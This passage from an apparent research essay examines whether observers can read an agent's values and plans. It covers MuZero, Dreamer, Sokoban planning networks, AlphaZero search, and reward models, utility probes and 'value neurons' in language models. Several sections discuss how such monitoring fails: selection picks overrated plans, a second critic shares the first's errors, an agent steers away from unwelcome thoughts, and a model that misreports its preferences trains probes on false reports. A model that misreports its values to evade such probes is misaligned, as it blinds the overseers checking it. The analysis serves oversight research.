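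Even the values may be wrong for unusual plans. *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) tested how well the learned model evaluates policies not encountered in training, and found that it generalises poorly to them. This limits how much the search can improve on what the program already does. The policy head reduces the problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. That would not help an observer who used the model to evaluate a plan the agent would normally never consider, so the values would be least reliable for the strange plans she might most want to check.

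MuZero also learns values in a somewhat circular way. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), it trains its value estimates on targets from tree search, which uses the learned model and the value head. A mistake in either could therefore affect the targets until actual rewards correct it.

Dreamer, a family of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also imagines the future as lists of numbers. But the usual versions include a decoder trained to reconstruct the agent's camera image from each list. The decoder can also turn imagined states into pictures, so an observer can watch an imagined sequence as video and read the critic's value for each frame. If the robot were a Dreamer agent, the observer might see the vase fall in that video.

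She might also miss it. A vase that covers 2 by 2 pixels makes up about 0.1% of a 64 by 64 pixel image, so the model can leave it out and still reconstruct the image almost perfectly. And a clear picture of a broken vase wouldn't show whether the vase had affected the value. To find out, she would have to change only the vase and read the value again, as Naderi and colleagues did with the diamonds in Crafter.

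The two programs also use imagination at different times. MuZero searches before it moves, so its search tree contains the options it compared. Dreamer uses imagined sequences to train its actor and critic, and then the actor chooses actions without search. An observer who runs the world model forward while Dreamer is playing can forecast what the agent will do, but the agent doesn't use that forecast to choose its actions.

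### Plans in Sokoban networks

An agent can also learn to plan without being given a search algorithm or a world model. The evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network for such problems, an actor-critic system with a memory that repeats its internal computation three times before each move.

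In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square, yet it did far better than a probe trained on the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate if the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

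To find out whether the network used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then edited the network's activity to mark the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never step on, and the first square of the long route as its next step. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% with random edits of similar size. When they tried to make it push a box the long way, they succeeded in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% with random edits.

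An observer can read the agent's plan, and changing the plan changes what the agent does. It is much less clear whether she can also read a value for the plan. Bush and colleagues argue from examples that the agent evaluates its plans. In one, the agent first plans a blocked route and then replaces it with a longer one. These examples show that the network revises bad plans, but not that it gives each plan a score.

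In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked for a value that the network assigns to each plan, but their probe for it failed. A separate probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of the moves 50 steps in advance. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The critic's output was available throughout, but it is a single forecast for the agent's whole situation and doesn't compare routes.

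A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), suggests where the comparison might take place. It identifies parts of the network that work like maps of the board, each for one direction of movement. High activity on a square in the "right" map means a box on that square will go right. Learned connections extend these paths one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

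The researchers think this activity resembles a value for each move, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But the activity along a path doesn't reflect the reward's penalty of 0.1 for each step. Placing a box on a target earns 1, so without discounting, a four-step route to a target is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and an eight-step route is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The agent usually prefers short routes because they connect to the box sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

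An observer who read only the activity on the two finished paths could therefore conclude that the agent doesn't care about distance, although it nearly always behaves as if it does. The preference lies in how the network builds its plans, and no stored number represents it. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the critic counts the active squares in these maps. If that is right, its output summarises a plan that the network has already formed, and turning that number up wouldn't make the agent choose differently. This would count against Herd's button, at least in networks of this kind. Taufeeque and colleagues studied only one network in detail, though they found the main parts of the mechanism in four others.

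Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. This habit is also easy to misread. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the agent's plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and that making it wait six steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When they trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced much of the circling. The agent was apparently gaining time to plan, so an observer who read its plan at the start of a circle would often have found it unfinished.

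### Choosing the plan that looks best

A planner that picks the highest score also tends to pick the largest error. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans, all of them really worth 0. Its critic's score for each is off by a random amount, with errors that are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is about 0, but the agent chooses the best-looking plan, and that plan will look worth about 2.5. The more plans the agent compares, the worse this becomes:

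| Plans compared | Expected score of the best-looking plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0 |

The critic is as accurate in the last row as in the first. An observer who checked it on ordinary plans and found no bias would still be misled about the plans the agent chose.

Planning is still useful despite this. If the plans' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans will have a score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. It is much better than a plan picked at random, but only half as good as it looks. An observer who knew the typical size of the errors could correct for this by halving the score.

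Rare, large errors are harder to correct. Suppose the critic is exactly right about 999 plans in 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by 10 points. An agent that considers 100 plans has about a 10% chance of coming across an overrated one, but at 5,000 plans the chance is more than 99%. If the plans' true values differ by less than 10 points, the agent will then choose an overrated plan. A test of the critic on a few hundred plans could easily miss the problem.

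Tree search offers some protection against wrong values. In the chess example, the value head overrated the capture, but the high score led the search to explore the moves that followed and find the trap. This works because AlphaZero simulates moves using the actual rules of chess. MuZero's search uses a learned model, so if the model is wrong about the reply, searching further may not help.

An observer could also check the chosen plan with a second critic that plays no part in choosing plans. If its errors are unrelated to the first critic's, its score for the plan will average 0, the true value, and the observer can treat the gap between 2.5 and 0 as a warning. But a second critic trained on the same examples, like a monitoring head, may share the first one's mistakes. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second critic will score the plan at about 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 on average,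 which shrinks the gap to about 0.5.

In Byrnes's theory, learning could add to this selection. He says the brain's thought generator and the thought assessors that evaluate its thoughts work against each other because different signals train them. When his boss once yelled at him, he badly wanted not to cry, but his assessors classed the situation as one for crying, and he cried. The thought generator also has some indirect influence over the assessors. For example, Byrnes can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain.

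A brain-like AGI might influence its critic in a similar way without intending to. Its thought generator would learn to produce thoughts that score well, including some that the critic overrates. Experience will correct the critic about a plan that fails within minutes, but if a plan takes ten years, the correction may come far too late, and until then an observer would see only a high score.

### Plans the agent never considers

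A search tree has no entry for a move the search didn't try. In McGrath and colleagues' version of AlphaZero, the program ran 800 simulations for each move of self-play. With c = 1 and a leading move whose average stays at 0.25, the program will try a new move only if P × √800 is more than about 0.25, so a move to which the policy head gives less than about 0.9% would get no simulations, even if it was the best move on the board. The designers add random noise to the policy head's probabilities during self-play, partly so that the search sometimes tries moves it would otherwise neglect.

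The moves that the policy head neglects can depend on accidents of training. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, two training runs of AlphaZero gave one of Black's replies a probability of about 90% and another less than 5%. Two other runs gave the second reply more than 85% and the first less than 8%. According to chess theory, the two replies differ little. So if a program spends almost no time on a move, an observer can't conclude that the program weighed the move and rejected it.

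In chess she could play the neglected move on the board and get a score from the value head. With an AGI, she would have to think of the plan herself before she could get a score for it. She would also need to remember that the score is for a plan she suggested, which the agent might never have come up with.

People tend to drop unpleasant thoughts, as Byrnes describes in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, and this can also hide a plan's drawbacks. In AlphaZero, a bad reply has a lasting effect on a move's score, as the trapped queen did on the capture's average. But a person who pictures her business failing may turn to something else, and her plan then looks as attractive as before unless the bad thought changes what her critic has learned.

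Averaging the readings would obscure a brief negative one. If the thought of the business scores +3 on 20 readings and the thought of failure scores −4 on a single reading before she drops it, the average is still about +2.7. Recording the lowest readings and what the agent was thinking about at the time would be more useful. Even then, there would be no low reading to record if the agent had learned to steer away from a subject before the thought fully formed.

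Some actions involve no comparison of plans. AlphaZero can play without search by choosing the move that its policy head gives the highest probability, in which case its value head has no part in the choice. A larger agent might search before some actions and rely on its actor for the rest, especially when it has to act quickly. A programmer could log which actions followed a search, so that an observer would know when there were plan values to read.

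## Utility probes and reward models in language models

AlphaZero keeps its value head when it plays, but a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT usually has none by the time people use it. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To learn what it values, researchers have studied the networks that judge its answers during training, fitted a scale to its choices, and searched its internal activity for something that behaves like a score.

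### What is left of the critic after training

Developers first train a language model to continue human text. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Christian, Kirk and colleagues explain in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score that fits those choices:

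P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. This stage usually uses an actor-critic method, in which a value head predicts the final score before the response is complete.

| Network | What it takes in | What it puts out | Part of the deployed chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | a prompt and a whole response | a score for how much people would like it | usually not |
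| Value head | a prompt and the response so far | a forecast of that score | usually not |
| Language model | the conversation so far | probabilities for the next token | yes |

In Byrnes's terms, the reward model corresponds to the innate circuits, the value head to the critic and the language model to the actor. A reward model can therefore show what training rewarded, but the agent may want something else, as in the heroin example. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also warn against confusing a reward model's scores with the language model's own values. Some developers train directly on the comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to read.

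The scores also have no natural zero. If two responses score 2 and 1, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred, and it gives the same chance if they score 12 and 11. A negative score therefore doesn't amount to a rejection, as a negative valence does. And since people only compare responses to the same prompt, the formula doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

### Scoring every one-word answer

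Christian and colleagues used ten publicly available reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others. The larger vocabulary allows 65 billion two-token answers, so they used an automated search for longer answers and found similar biases.

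The result is nearly a list of how positive or negative each word is. In one of the smaller models, "love", "wonder", "hope" and "joy" scored around 4, while "murderers", "Hitler" and "ransomware" scored below −9. But "pathologist" also scored −9.25, close to "killers". The word is a poor answer to the question, and its score doesn't show how the model would rate a pathologist in any other context.

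The rankings differed greatly between reward models, even those from the same developer. An observer therefore couldn't assume that two models trained for much the same purpose would give similar scores. The models also tended to overrate common words.

The scores also depended on how the question was worded. When it asked for something great, the scores separated positive words from one another more finely than negative ones. A negative question reversed this, which Christian and colleagues compare to framing effects in people. An observer who wants to know what a reward model penalises most should therefore ask a negative question, not just look at the lowest scores from a positive one.

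Several reward models gave very low scores to words for groups of people, including Jews, Black people and gay people. Christian and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. Raters presumably marked down hostile responses containing those words, and the reward models then penalised the words themselves. If so, a linear critic makes the same mistake when it credits whatever happened to be in mind. The low scores are a fault and could affect any chatbot trained on them, but an observer would be wrong to read them as a wish to harm those groups.

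Christian and colleagues also tried reading the answers from the probabilities of fine-tuned language models. The most likely tokens were often words such as "The" and "A", which can begin almost any sentence. They note that another prompt might have worked better.

### Fitting a utility to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". They were asked about each pair ten times in each order, because a model may favour one letter regardless of the outcome it labels.

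They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their formula, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 69% of the time. As with reward models, only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

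Five hundred outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues by default asked models about roughly 9,000 of them and tested the utilities on held-back pairs. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The largest models gave circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in less than 1% of sampled triples. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites other tests in which language models came close to the economist's standard of rational choice, and later models departed from it less.

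Some of the preferences had the structure of a value function. The researchers described scenarios with two starting points and two endings, such as working hard or not and then getting a promotion or not. If hard work leads to promotion 70% of the time and slacking 20% of the time, and promotion is worth 1 and no promotion 0, the starting points should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. The utilities of larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities that made promotion less likely after hard work. This is some evidence that the models rank certain outcomes as means to others, although they could have learned the ranking from what people write about work and promotion.

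Utilities predicted the models' answers less well when the models could answer freely. On questions such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. These answers were still stated choices rather than actions.

### What a utility probe measures

If a model's choices follow a utility, its internal activity might represent that utility. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's activity when given a description of that outcome alone. The probes predicted choices little better than chance in a model with 1 billion parameters, but nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the answers in a model with 70 billion. So when a large model processes a description of a single outcome, its activity contains information that predicts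 how it will later rank that outcome against others.

The monkey decoders learned from rewards of known size, but these probes learned from the model's own answers, so if the model consistently misreported a preference, they would learn the false report. Researchers might get a better probe by training it on outcomes the model had no reason to lie about, then applying it to sensitive ones and checking where it disagreed with the model's answers. Even then, the probe might track what people generally approve of, which a model has to represent anyway to predict what they write.

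To change a model's utilities, the team simulated a citizens' assembly, with a language model playing the citizens, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give the assembly's answers. They did not edit the activity that the probes read. The trained model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but in free-form answers it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. This method differs greatly from Herd's button, because it trained the model's answers and may have left whatever produces its other behaviour largely unchanged.

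### Answers that change with the format

The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get this figure, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of (the difference in b ÷ a), so a modest change in the answers can turn a shocking figure into a much milder one. With a hypothetical slope of 0.25, for example, a utility gap of 0.58 gives a rate of ten to one, and half that gap gives about three to one.

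*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o for eleven countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

They found instability in other models. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the options or whether the model answered with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, the models compared cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. The biggest shift came from asking the models to give their reasons before their ratings.

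In their own checks, Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated across seven languages, typing errors, different option labels and long passages of unrelated computer code. They also partly answer the complaint about forced choices. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick "A" regardless of the order of the options, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Averaging the two orders turns this tendency into a 50–50 split, so the method can register indifference without offering it as an option.

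Exchange rates can be unstable even when utilities are highly correlated. A critic reran the released code with options that stated who would die as well as who would be saved, and GPT-4o's rate fell from about six American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. Mazeika replied that repeated runs of the original question gave nearly identical rates, and that the new wording described different states of the world. He also accepted that a model has no single utility function, and said that the rates moved much closer to 1 when the model could reason first.

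A model can give repeatable results in one format and different results in another. GPT-4o may have a slight lean that shows only when it has to choose, or "No preference" may be the answer its training favours when the topic is the worth of human lives. Neither experiment shows whom it would help if it ran a hospital. An observer should give more weight to preferences that hold across several formats, and treat the ranking as more reliable than the exact rates. The models in both studies date from around 2024, and newer ones may be more or less stable.

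### Neurons that track success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou's *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct counterpart of a critic's score. Reward here means a correct answer, so the value of a half-finished solution is the chance that the model will get the problem right from there. The researchers trained a small network by the temporal-difference rule to estimate this value from the language model's internal activity. They then removed the inputs that the network relied on least. With less than 1% of its inputs left, it predicted success about as well as before. They called the neurons that supplied the remaining inputs value neurons.

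Before the model had written anything, these neurons predicted success only moderately well. Given one problem that the model would solve and one that it wouldn't, they ranked the pair correctly about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of problems. Question length alone ranked pairs correctly 62% of the time, and for one of the four models it was more accurate than the neurons on both sets. The neurons may therefore partly track how hard a question looks. By the end of an answer, their ranking accuracy was mostly above 80%.

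To test whether the neurons mattered, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the activity in a single layer to zero. They did this separately in four layers of a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems:

| Neurons set to zero | Average share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Chosen at random | 74.6% |
| Those most useful for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| Chosen by a standard measure of importance | 65.8% |
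| Value neurons | 20.3% |

In one layer where Xu and colleagues compared tasks, damaging the value neurons sharply reduced performance on mathematics and science questions but hardly changed recall of facts. They take this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward, but the damage could also affect long answers more than short ones, whatever the neurons represent. If it gave each step a 2% chance of going wrong, a one-step answer would avoid error 98% of the time, but a forty-step solution only 45% of the time. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity. As with silencing a region of a monkey's brain, a smaller intervention would be more informative. An experimenter could slightly raise the value neurons' activity while the model considered one approach to a problem, and see whether the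 model became more likely to use it.

The same paper describes "dopamine neurons" that track changes in value. The researchers stopped the model after each paragraph and had it finish the solution several times to estimate its chance of success. If a paragraph raises that chance from 30% to 80%, the temporal-difference error is 0.5, ignoring discounting. The activity of a small group of neurons predicted these errors, rising when the model found a key step and falling when it made a mistake. The researchers trained and tested only on changes larger than 0.3, so it is unclear whether the neurons also track the smaller changes at ordinary steps.

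The researchers also used the signal to select paragraphs. The model wrote four versions of each, and they kept the one with the highest predicted error. Across three models, this raised the average share of problems solved to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a version at random and 67.3% for using the model's own estimate of how likely each version was to be right. So the signal contains useful information, but because the researchers made the selection, the experiment doesn't show that the model selects its own thoughts this way, and the neurons' names aren't evidence that it does.

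Many of the same value neurons appeared across different sets of problems and in two models trained from the same starting point, which would help an observer who wanted to calibrate a readout once and reuse it. But every task had a definite measure of success, so a high reading would indicate that the model was likely to succeed at its assigned task and would not reveal any aim of the model's own.

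### Emotion concepts and the model's own state

Researchers can also look for features in a model's activity that represent fear, anger or joy, then strengthen them and see how the model's behaviour changes. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts that such features can influence behaviour but urges caution about what they are. A model can represent fear because a character in a story is afraid, or because the user is. Human writing is full of relations between emotions, and a model that learned to predict it would learn them too. If strengthening a feature for fear makes the model write more cautiously, that may only show that the model uses the concept of fear to predict text.

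The 2026 paper requires activity that tracks the system's own history and circumstances as evidence that an emotion belongs to the system. This is similar to Byrnes's distinction between real and imagined valence. One could, for example, compare a model reading about a programmer whose code keeps failing with a model whose own code keeps failing. An observer could learn little about the model's own state from a frustration feature that responded equally to both. If the feature responded only to the model's own failures and made the model more likely to give up, it would be much closer to a motive.

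### Whether the results carry over to a brain-like AGI

Byrnes would not draw conclusions about a brain-like AGI from any of these experiments. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that the abilities of language models come overwhelmingly from imitation, in which training turns observed text directly into behaviour. He considers this unlike anything in biology, including the way people copy one another, because people imitate others only when they want to. A brain-like AGI would act on its critic's scores, and he calls it and language models "profoundly different algorithm classes".

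If he is right, a utility function fitted to a language model's answers may mostly describe the people whose writing the model learned from. The same could be true of the probes and the emotion features. Finding that a language model ranks outcomes much as decent people do would then be no reason to expect the same from an AGI that learned from a reward function.

The argument is weaker for language models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning, since it is hard to draw a sharp line between language models and reinforcement learners when a system is partly both. The mathematics model that Xu and colleagues damaged learned from rewards for correct answers, and a value estimate for that reward is what a critic would compute. Byrnes can reply that imitation still supplied most of what the model could do. The disagreement is then about how much rewards have shaped a model's behaviour,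 which will vary between models and may grow as developers train on longer tasks.

The measurement problems in language models carry over to a brain-like AGI more easily than the findings about motives do, because the problems come from the methods themselves. A scale built from comparisons has no zero in any system, and a probe trained on a system's own reports will reproduce the false ones. The CoinRun and Crafter agents are better evidence than language models about what a learned critic comes to value, because they learned from rewards and had no human behaviour to imitate.

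Researchers could test part of the dispute by training the same value probe on a language model before and after reinforcement learning. If the signal the probe detects was just as strong beforehand, and adjusting it never changed the model's behavior, it would probably be a by-product of predicting text, as Byrnes would expect. If reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and the model began using it to choose its next step, researchers would have much more reason to treat it as a critic.
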